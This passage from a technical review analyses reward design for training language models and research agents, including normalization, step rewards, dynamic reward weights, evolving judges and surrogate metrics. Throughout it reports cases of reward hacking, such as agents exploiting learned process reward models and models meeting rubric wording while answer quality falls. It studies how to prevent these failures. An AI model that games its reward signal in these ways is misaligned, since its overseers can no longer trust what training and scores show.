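effective weight = chosen weight × (standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the sum)

If all the answers in a group earn the same amount of some reward, that reward has no influence on the update. The remaining rewards then determine the update, however small their weights. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns an extra 0.01. If all eight answers in a group are correct and half are short, only the reward for short answers affects the update.

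| Group | Effective weight on correctness | Effective weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, two of them short | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| None correct | 0 | 1.00 |

When every answer in a group is wrong, the update favors short answers as strongly as it favors correct ones in other groups. Cutting the bonus to 0.0001 would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the cut. Hard questions produce the most groups with no correct answer, so the model could learn to answer them briefly instead of working through them. Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers prevents this, since a group of wrong answers then has no reward differences to magnify. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but skips the division, which keeps small bonuses small.

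Adding the rewards before normalizing can also hide how good an answer was. Suppose a group has two answers, and each of two rewards is worth 1. If one answer earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of +1 whether it earns one reward or both. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix called GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, then adds the results. With GDPO, the better answer gets +1 for one reward and +2 for both, before a final rescaling across the batch.

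Separate normalization, however, magnifies noise. In an example with four answers, the model has almost mastered one reward, so the scores on it differ only by random amounts of about 0.05. Only one answer earns the other, harder reward. Normalizing turns the random differences into advantages of ±1.41, close to the +1.73 for earning the harder reward. The successful answer can then total 0.32, while an unsuccessful one totals 0.84.

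### When rewards for intermediate steps help

An outcome reward may teach the model very little if a task takes many steps. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters that takes in both images and text. It acted in two simulators, one with household tasks that can take 20 steps or more and one with shorter tasks for a robot arm. The reward at each turn was

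reward = success + subgoal + behavior

The agent received the success reward only when it completed the task. It received the subgoal reward the first time it met an intermediate condition, such as moving the gripper close to the right object. In the household tasks, the behavior term penalized impossible actions, such as picking something up while already holding an object. In the arm tasks, it depended on how accurately the model described the scene.

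On types of task not used in training, the two extra rewards raised success from 46% to 60% in the household simulator, but only from 41.7% to 43.8% in the robot-arm simulator. The robot-arm percentages are consistent with a test of 96 tasks, so the gain there would be two tasks and could easily be chance. Adding only one of the extra rewards gave limited gains in both simulators.

Without supervised training on examples first, the model started with no relevant skills, and reinforcement learning left it at 0% on every task even with the extra rewards. How the algorithm assigned credit mattered about as much as the rewards. Estimating the value of each whole turn instead of each token raised success on household tasks by 12 points.

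ERA's rules read the simulator's state directly, but most written reasoning has no such rules. Developers can instead train a process reward model to score the steps, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's errors. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent trained this way improved until its success rate levelled off. In a test with a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent showed clear signs of reward hacking. The researchers also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but the scores from all of them kept rising during training, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

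DeepSeek's researchers decided against process reward models for their 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They explained that it is hard to divide general reasoning into well-defined steps and to tell whether each step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling could not scale. They also expected a process reward model to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would take more computation and complicate training.

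*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also rewards only task completion, partly to avoid reward hacking and partly to keep different kinds of task in balance. Its version of GRPO couldn't reliably use step rewards anyway, because it compares the total rewards of whole attempts. A reward for a good third step would credit every other step equally.

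ERA's results don't contradict these failures, because ERA used rules that a simulator could check, while the reward hacking involved learned scores. Step rewards seem worth using on long tasks where progress can be checked reliably. Developers who use a learned score also need to measure the outcome, to see when the score diverges from it.

### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward is intrinsic because it comes from the model's own probabilities or from how often its answers agree, so it needs no answer key. It favors answers that the model already considers likely, whereas a curiosity bonus rewards prediction errors.

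Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can improve accuracy at first. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time on three-quarters of the questions. On the rest, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 55%. If the reward makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 75%. The model has learned no new facts, and it now always gets the remaining quarter of the questions wrong.

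Further training can then do harm, because the reward doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified confidence. The model could even earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *No Free Lunch*, a 2025 study of several confidence rewards for mathematical reasoning, found that the rewards improved untuned models early in training, but that with more training the models' accuracy fell below its starting level. Africa and Ting's models failed in a similar way when they graded their own summaries.

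Using a model's confidence as a reward can reduce the number of known answers needed for training, but a developer still needs some to measure accuracy and stop training when it peaks.

### Weights that follow the spread of the rewards

Several recent methods adjust the weights during training. The cheapest ones use only statistics of the rewards in the mix. He, Bi and colleagues noticed that a model learns some rewards much faster than others, and that a mastered reward contributes mostly noise. SAW therefore gives each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation:

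coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

SAW recalculates this for every batch. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). This is about 9.9 when the model succeeds 1% of the time, 1 at 50% and 0.1 at 99%. SAW therefore gives more weight to rewards that the model rarely earns, which could help with a sparse goal. But the weight is zero if no answer in the batch succeeds, so SAW, like a meta-gradient, doesn't help before the first success.

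The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to call software tools. They used one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps. SAW then moved weight to the format reward, and the model learned the format sooner than it did with equal weights. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

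| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains range from 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each figure averages four evaluations, which does not remove variation between training runs. On a summarization task, SAW raised the total score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. However, the same language-model judge provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so this test could not detect a model that had learned to exploit the judge.

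SAW adds less than 3% to the time for each training step. A developer who cares more about correctness than format still has to multiply in a fixed priority weight, because SAW does not rank rewards by importance. The researchers tested it with only two rewards.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, use the spread within each group of answers to decide how much a judge should count. A program scores the format and accuracy of a tool call, and a language model gives the reasoning a score from 0 to 1. Let s_out be the standard deviation of the program's score within the group, and s_mix the standard deviation of the program's score plus the judge's. Then

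w = s_mix / (s_out + s_mix)

advantage = (1 − w) × advantage from the program's score + w × advantage from the sum

If the judge adds no spread, w is one half, and it approaches 1 if the program's score hardly distinguishes the answers. AWPO sets w to zero when the program's score is at its maximum, and also when w exceeds a cap, as protection against a noisy judge. If the cap is below 1, the judge has no effect when the program gives every answer in a group the same score, even though only the judge's scores differ in that group.

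AWPO also gives more weight to questions of medium difficulty and limits the size of updates when it relies heavily on the judge. Lin and colleagues tested it on three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives accuracy on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, in which the model calls tools during a conversation.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
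| Program's score only, with GRPO | 15.5% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
| AWPO with the plain sum (w = 1) | 15.5% | 48.1% | 38.1% |
| Full AWPO | 18.6% | 52.1% | 40.5% |

Models trained with the variable weight scored 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than those trained with the plain sum. The paper highlights a 10.5-point gain over GRPO for the 4-billion-parameter model, but GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training. The gain over the untrained model was 4.1 points. For this model, removing the extra weight on medium-difficulty questions lowered the score by 7.5 points, a larger drop than from replacing the variable weight with the plain sum.

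### Weights that follow gradients and targets

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one method measures how training on each reward would affect all the rewards together. Let ∇Jᵢ be the gradient for reward i and ∇J_sum the sum of the gradients for all the rewards. The influence of reward i is

Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · ∇J_sum

The method multiplies each weight by e raised to a constant times its influence Iᵢ, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The formula resembles a meta-gradient, but it compares each reward with the whole mix instead of with the ultimate reward. Each gradient is also part of the sum, so a reward with a large gradient can increase its own weight. If two rewards have gradients of 3 and −1, their sum is 2 and their influences are 6 and −2, so the first reward gains weight whether or not it matters more.

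Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning. The weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The table gives the results with GRPO. Each row averages the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that no other checkpoint from the same training setup matched or beat on all three measures.

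| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, favoring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favoring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |

The learned weights made answers shorter and clearer without losing accuracy. But another experiment in the same study used a constant learning rate, among other differences, and there the fixed weights that favored brevity and clarity gave 83.7% accuracy, an answer length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. Better training settings may therefore achieve nearly as much as learned weights. With REINFORCE, a simpler learning algorithm, learned weights reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed weights.

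The method needs a separate gradient for each reward. When He, Bi and colleagues ran it on their tool-calling task, each training step took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long as with fixed weights. The method also cannot remove a real conflict between goals. Lu and colleagues found that shorter answers made two other models less accurate, and the method helped those models little.

Girgis and colleagues let the designer set targets instead of weights. For each kind of unwanted behavior, the designer chooses an acceptable rate, and training adjusts the weight on the penalty:

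change in weight ∝ observed rate − target rate

If the target is 1% and the model breaks the rule in 5% of attempts, the penalty grows until the rate falls. In a grid world with lava and a battery that ran down, each with a target of 1%, this method worked more reliably when the researchers normalized the reward and the penalties separately. When they added the reward and penalties before normalizing, raising one penalty's weight also changed the effective weights of the others. A target rate is easier to understand than a weight, but the method does not test whether 1% is the right target.

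### Weights tested on held-out questions

None of these rules tests whether a reward is worth having. Suppose a developer accidentally adds a reward for exclamation marks to one for correct answers. If half the answers contain an exclamation mark and 80% are correct, SAW gives two-thirds of the weight to exclamation marks, because that reward varies more. The gradient-based rule also gives the useless reward a positive influence, even if it is unrelated to the others, because the sum includes its gradient. To detect the mistake, the training procedure has to measure whether a different weight leads to more correct answers.

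A full outer loop measures the ultimate reward on questions kept out of the inner loop. Methods that use only the spread or gradients of the mixed rewards can make training on the mix more efficient, but they assume that the mix represents the goal.

Lu and colleagues' other method does use a validation set, but not to change the balance between rewards. It keeps a record of the best combinations of accuracy, brevity and clarity so far. The hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that these combinations match or beat. If the latest checkpoint enlarges the hypervolume by ΔV, the method multiplies the whole reward for the next batch by

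0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔV)

The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to nearly 2 and doesn't change the ratio the user set between the rewards. Standard GRPO should cancel the multiplier because it divides by the standard deviation. In the GRPO experiments, accuracy changed by +1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 points for the three sets of weights. If the multiplier did cancel, these changes show how much results can vary by chance, and many of the gains from other weighting methods are no larger.

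He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, come closest to a full outer loop. Their method balances imitation of worked solutions against a reward for correct answers. They treat imitation as a dense reward for following a good path, and minimize

(1 − μ) × reinforcement learning loss + μ × imitation loss

The outer loop measures the reward for correct answers on a validation set. Every so often, it adjusts μ by the same kind of one-step meta-gradient as LIRPG, raising μ if imitation is helping more than reinforcement learning. A second term adjusts μ at every step according to how random the model's outputs are. He, Feng and Li intend this term to strengthen imitation when the outputs become too erratic, but the sign in their published formula would weaken it instead.

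They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and on three tests of other kinds of reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| AMFT without the randomness term | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| AMFT without the meta-gradient | 57.0% | 60.5% |
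| Full AMFT | 61.3% | 63.3% |

The meta-gradient added 4.3 points in mathematics and 2.8 in other reasoning. Removing the randomness term lowered scores more than removing the meta-gradient did, so the outer loop was not enough by itself. He, Feng and Li describe the meta-gradient as long-term, but it looks only one update ahead, which leaves it open to short-horizon bias. The main results also don't include the same training with μ held constant, so it is unclear how much of the gain a well-chosen fixed weight would have achieved.

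Tuning a single number, μ, on the validation set carries little risk of overfitting, since μ cannot store the answers to individual questions. But the set has to represent the tasks that matter. The researchers list the validation set's quality and the extra computation as limitations.

### Changing the judge during training

AMFT's outer loop works because math problems have known correct answers. Open-ended writing and goals such as a user's well-being do not, so training for them often relies on a judge. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two usual weaknesses of a fixed reward model. The reward model gives almost the same score to answers with subtle differences in quality, and the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors. GRPO can make both worse by magnifying small differences in score, including mistaken ones.

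*RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on detailed rubrics learn to satisfy the wording while the overall quality of their answers falls. Its method looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. It also describes another approach, Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model does not keep training on the same rubric.

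Other methods revise the judge as training goes on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces Dynalize, which works in three steps:

1. A separate language model periodically reads the trained model's answers along with their reward scores.
2. It looks for bad behaviors that seem to earn high scores, and writes a penalty for each.
3. A judge applies the current list of penalties to every new answer, while the original reward model continues to score quality.

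The researchers also retrained the reward model on the bad behaviors that Dynalize had found, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Training on longer conversations with a simulated user did not prevent it either. In both settings, adding Dynalize improved performance over the reward model alone.

*Cooper* (2025) reports more success updating a reward model alongside the policy. It uses rules that check answers to get reliable examples of correct ones, and the researchers found that continual updates reduced reward hacking. Cooper may do better than Dynalize because it can correct its reward model with answers known to be right, whereas Dynalize works on preferences, where no rule can settle which answer is better.

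In *RubricEM* (2026), the judge and the agent develop together. The judge adds new criteria and new kinds of failure to its rubrics as the agent's attempts reveal them. The agent also writes reflections on its past attempts, which guide later ones, and a language-model judge rewards these reflections too.

A revised rubric can correct failures that a fixed one would miss, but in Dynalize and RubricEM the revisions depend on a language model's judgment of what went wrong. That judgment is another proxy, higher in the hierarchy. If an answer is bad in a way that neither the judge nor the model revising the criteria recognizes, it will keep earning a high reward.

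## Research agents rewarded for surprise

Scientific research agents also have few outcomes to learn from. Their ultimate reward is a finding that holds up and matters, which can take years to establish, so they work towards signals that arrive sooner.

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise or novelty | As soon as a test has run | Mistakes are surprising too |
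| Benchmark or simulator score | Minutes to days | The simulator may leave something out |
| A judge's rating | Minutes from a model, months from human reviewers | The judge may prefer plausible work to correct work |
| Replication | Hours to years | A result can hold up and still not matter |
| Later use by other researchers | Years | Fashion also attracts users |

Surprise is an intrinsic reward, because it depends on what the agent expected.

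### Scoring a change in belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Language-model agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data and check the result. The reward depends on how much the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis.

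To estimate this belief, the system prompts the model n times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, with n = 30 for GPT-4o. Let k₁ be the number of "true" answers. The system then gives the model the experimental result and prompts it n more times. Let k₂ be the number of "true" answers in this second round.

belief before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

These are the averages of two probability distributions, and Bayesian surprise measures how far apart the distributions are. The second formula includes k₁ because the model's new answers alone would not reflect its earlier belief. For example, GPT-4o's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 0.51, and combining them with its earlier answers gave 0.74.

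The original search used a simpler reward, which was 1 if the belief crossed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the test and only 3 are after it, the belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45 and the reward is 1. If 9 are "true" after the test, the belief falls only to 0.55 and the reward is 0.

This rule rewards a drop from 16 "true" answers to 14 as much as a drop from 30 to 0. If the model is evenly split and the experiment provides no information, random variation in the model's answers earns the reward about a third of the time. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues made the reward proportional to the size of the change. They also let the model choose among five degrees of belief or decline to answer.

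The rewards steer a tree search, in which each hypothesis can lead to several follow-up hypotheses. The system gives each branch a score:

average reward in the branch + C√(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

The second term favors branches that the search has rarely tried, much like the bandit in Agent57. After choosing a branch, the system shows the model the experiments along it and asks for a new experiment.

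The researchers ran the search on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5 to 29% more surprising results than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, a greedy search that always followed the best branch did equally well. These comparisons measure how well each method finds surprising results, but they don't test whether surprise is a good thing to reward.

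### What a model's surprise is worth

To find out whether people were surprised by the same hypotheses as the model, the researchers had three human raters score each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based simply on asking the model for its opinion. The table gives the raters' average scores, from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in the search | Surprise | Interest | Usefulness |
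|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of the results that surprised the model also surprised the raters. The raters were recruited online and had a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field, although the paper calls them domain experts. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Among the raters most familiar with the dataset and its field, the figure was 62%.

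Rewarding agents for Bayesian surprise did not lead to findings that were rated more interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these two qualities are too subjective to guide a search. Another possible explanation is that surprise adds little to a finding's value, and one-minute ratings can't show which explanation is right. The researchers chose surprise partly because a 2023 study by Shi and Evans linked surprising research to greater impact. But published research has usually passed some review, while an agent's result may be surprising only because it is wrong.

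As a model becomes better informed, a larger share of its surprises come from errors in the tests. Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses and each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer. If the model's beliefs are right for 400 hypotheses, the tests produce about 95 real surprises and 20 false ones. If its beliefs are right for 475, they produce about 24 of each, so half the surprises are errors. Annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% to be valid and correctly coded. But a correct analysis can still find a pattern that exists in one dataset by chance.

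Bayesian surprise uses the same formula as the information gain that Viteri and colleagues studied, but their guarantee doesn't apply to this system. The guarantee requires beliefs to accumulate, while this system estimates a new starting belief for each hypothesis and never retrains the model. A reworded hypothesis could therefore earn the reward again. The system removes duplicates only after the search ends, although the tree search produced few of them.

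### Rewriting the objectives

Scientists who design drugs or materials usually optimize scores that only approximate their goal. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, a system that revises these scores. Its inner loop searches for designs that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, one language-model agent analyzes the designs, another proposes new objectives and weights, and a third writes code to compute the objectives. Scientists can take part or let the system run alone.

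In the antibiotic task, SAGA started with scores for predicted activity against bacteria, novelty, safety and ease of synthesis, and a penalty for resembling known antibiotics. An optimizer that kept these objectives fixed exploited the activity score by producing molecules that scored well on it but poorly on drug-likeness, a standard measure based on properties such as size.

The automatic version of SAGA had the same problem in its first round. Average predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.105, while drug-likeness fell by 0.054 to 0.725. The analyzer found that 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. In response, SAGA added a metabolic stability score, which starts at 1 and drops by 0.15 for each primary amine and 0.12 for each morpholine ring, and a drug-likeness score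 with penalties for complexity.

Du and colleagues report that these changes moved the best candidates towards both high activity and drug-likeness, but that objectives added after the first round did not clearly raise the share of molecules that passed their evaluation. The written instructions had asked for drug-likeness from the start, so SAGA was partly turning a stated requirement into a score.

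The researchers then tested 28 compounds in the laboratory. Experts had chosen them from available compounds that resembled SAGA's designs, some of which came from runs with human help. Four inhibited more than 80% of *E. coli* growth at a high dose when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria more permeable. One of the four also showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose, though its potency still needs improvement. The tests included no compounds from the fixed-objective optimizer, so they don't show whether revising the objectives produced better antibiotics.

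SAGA's other tasks were:

- **Nanobodies**, small antibodies, here designed to bind a protein that tumors use to evade the immune system. Three of 24 designs bound it in the laboratory.
- **DNA sequences** that increase gene activity in liver cells. SAGA beat the best existing method by nearly 50% on a computed measure of specificity.
- **Materials**, including superhard crystals and magnets without rare earths. Physics calculations gave its designs a better balance of properties than those of the comparison methods.
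- **Chemical separation.** An agent rewarded only for purity added equipment that did nothing. SAGA added objectives such as process complexity, which lowered costs while purity stayed high.

### Weights set by judgment

In SAGA's nanobody run, a language model set the weights. After the first round, the analyzer reported that scores for confidence in the predicted structure counted for too much. The planner cut the weight on one of these scores from 3 to 1 and raised the weight on avoiding sequences that cause manufacturing problems from 2 to 3. The next designs had fewer such sequences but also formed fewer hydrogen bonds with the target, so the planner raised the weight on hydrogen bonds from 3 to 4.

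SAGA sets these weights using a model's judgment of the designs, because the laboratory measures binding only after the design work is finished. A meta-gradient or an evolutionary search would need a measured outcome. Using a model's judgment means SAGA can revise the weights after a single round and add an objective that nobody had listed. But it never measures whether a weight of 4 leads to better binding than a weight of 3.

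The laboratory results support the model's judgment, but only weakly, because just three of the 24 nanobodies bound. SAGA's combined score separated those three from the other 21 (p = 0.03), which no single measure did.

Language models had written reward functions before SAGA. Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, used GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots. It trained a policy with each candidate reward, measured how well the policy did the task, and selected the candidate with the best task score. It then gave the results to GPT-4 so that it could improve that candidate.

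### Predicting what researchers will do next

Another stand-in for scientific value is the ability to produce ideas that researchers later publish. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to reach such an idea. The model asks multiple-choice questions about a paper it has not seen and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answers. If the model gave the picked answer probability p, that answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so one with a probability of 30% counts as 1.74 bits. The process ends when a judge model accepts the proposed idea as a match for the paper's central object and mechanism.

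Let K be the total number of bits charged to a guided run, including extra bits if the judge accepts the idea only some of the time. If the model sampled its own answers from its stated probabilities, it would repeat the same successful path with probability 2^(−K). Its chance of reaching the idea without help is therefore at least the average of 2^(−K) over the guided runs.

On 87 papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to reach a paper's idea. Choosing at random among three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits. Needing 69.9 bits guarantees only about one chance in 10²¹ of producing that particular idea unaided, but a model could still have many other good ideas. When Claude Opus 5 succeeded, about 60% of the bits it needed went to identifying missing keywords, which suggests that its initial guesses often lacked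 the key concepts.

*AutoDiscovery* rewards results that differ from the model's predictions, whereas this measure gives a model a better score for predicting the next published idea. Wen and colleagues use the measure as a benchmark, not as a training reward. A model trained on it would learn to predict popular work, because each target was the top-ranked paper of the day on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and research. A paper's ranking is available long before other researchers use the work, but it may not predict whether they will.

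### Rewarding replication

Replication tests whether a finding holds up, which is half of the ultimate reward. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, to reproduce figures from published papers. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a larger coding agent. It receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU (the type of chip used to train AI) to reproduce that figure. If the full experiment is too big, it must design a faithful smaller version.

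A judge model that can see the original figure examines Faraday's code and results and scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores, so the criteria have equal weight, and an attempt with 0 for integrity and 1 for everything else would still score 0.8. Training used a form of GRPO with eight attempts per task. The researchers averaged three judgments of each attempt to reduce noise.

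The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks used in training, and on 60% of 68 new tasks that applied AI to other sciences. In one example, an agent was supposed to learn certain skills. The best Claude attempt supplied those skills by hand, while Faraday trained the agent to acquire them.

Human researchers often disagreed with the judge. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the main judge and human experts ordered about 60% of pairs the same way (a correlation of 0.19). Two human experts agreed on about 65% of pairs, and two runs of the judge on 83%. The judge's greater consistency doesn't show that its rankings were right. In a separate study of 41 cases where the judge gave Faraday a large advantage, humans preferred Faraday to both competitors in 29. Because the cases were chosen this way, the result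 doesn't show whether humans would prefer Faraday on average.

Replication could also make surprise a safer reward, if an agent earned the reward only when a second test on independent data gave the same result. In the earlier example with about 24 real and 24 false surprises, a second test with the same 5% error rate would keep about 23 of the real ones and one of the false ones. Faraday's judge can't currently run this check because it compares each attempt with a published figure, which a new finding doesn't have.

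## Outcomes that arrive months later, such as user retention and well-being

The operator of a video app knows within seconds whether someone watched a clip to the end, but must wait months to find out whether that person still uses the app. This later outcome, called retention, is usually what the company cares about most. Clicks, likes and watch time are immediate rewards, and most recommenders rank items by a weighted sum of them:

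score = a₁ × predicted clicks + a₂ × predicted watch time + a₃ × predicted shares + …

Companies compare sets of weights, and most other changes, with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old version or the new one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about these tests. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. Most last between three days and three months, too short to observe the outcomes that companies prioritize.

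Short tests can point the wrong way, as in these cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar content for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
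| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the comparison group's after a year |
| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

Most of the experts think such reversals are rare and that publications overstate how common they are because reversals are interesting. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But systematic evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for months are not typical.

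### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a way to estimate a long-term effect from several short-term measures. It needs two sets of data. The experiment records who received the treatment and their short-term measures S. The historical data record S and the later outcome Y for other people, but not the treatment. Both may include characteristics X from before the treatment, such as age. The surrogate index is

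μ(s, x) = average Y in the historical data among people with S = s and X = x

and in a randomized experiment

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treatment group − average μ in the control group

If μ is linear, the estimate is a weighted sum of the short-term effects, and the mixing weights come from regressing Y on S in the historical data.

The method relies on three assumptions. First, treatment must be as good as random among people with the same X. Second, the relation between S, X and Y must be the same in both datasets. Third, among people with the same S and X, treatment must make no further difference to Y. This third assumption, called surrogacy, means that the short-term measures account for the whole effect of treatment on Y.

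Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated them using data from three other sites. From six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, they estimated a nine-year effect on employment that was close to the measured one, with standard errors 35% smaller.

A small example shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose that in past data, each extra hour of watching in a user's first week is associated with 0.5 more active days in month six. A new ranking rule adds an hour of first-week watching, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5 days. But the rule adds that hour by favoring misleading thumbnails. This annoys users and reduces active days in month six by 0.8, without reducing first-week watching. The real effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 days. A larger test would only make the company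 more confident in the wrong answer, while a survey question about annoyance might reveal the problem.

The historical relation can also mislead because people with plenty of free time watch more now and stay longer, whatever the app shows them. If an extra hour of watching itself adds only 0.1 days and free time explains the other 0.4, the index overstates the benefit fivefold. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding can even hide a fall in retention when engagement rises. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with unobserved confounding.

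Even so, simple indices often lead to the same decisions as waiting for long-term results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects at day 63. The index used only early readings of the long-term measure itself. Statistical conclusions based on it agreed with the day-63 results about 95% of the time, but it identified only 65 to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results would have supported launching.

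*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, effects estimated with an index were indistinguishable from effects on actual 18-month revenue. A targeting policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy.

### Weights from past experiments

A company with many completed tests can learn the weights from those instead of from historical correlations. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of a recommendation system. They combined three short-term metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction, choosing the weights to maximize the correlation between the combined metric's measured effect and the true long-term effect. For a single metric, this correlation is

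quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

The true correlation is what an infinitely large test would show. The noise comes from chance differences between the groups, and its variance halves when the number of users doubles. Take two hypothetical metrics:

| Metric | True correlation | Noise ratio in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with ten times as many users |
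|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The best weights depend on the size of the test, because B is the better guide in the small test but A is better in the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues adjust the weights for test size.

They evaluated the result on tests they had not used to fit the weights. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric showed a significant effect. The agreement score is the normalized difference between the number of tests where the metric and the long-term outcome moved significantly in the same direction and the number where they moved in opposite directions.

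| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights adjusted to test size | 0.181 | 0.666 |
| Fixed weights from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 |
| First metric alone | 0.062 | 0.611 |
| Second metric alone | 0.368 | 0.222 |
| Third metric alone | 0.166 | 0.104 |

The gain over fixed weights is modest, and the long-term effects used for scoring were noisy. The third metric added little to a mixture of the other two, so the method was mostly balancing two metrics.

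Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers tests that measure both a proxy and the company's main goal, or north star. A subscription service can see who renews by the end of a test, for example, but the effect is usually too small to detect. Chou's approximate formula is

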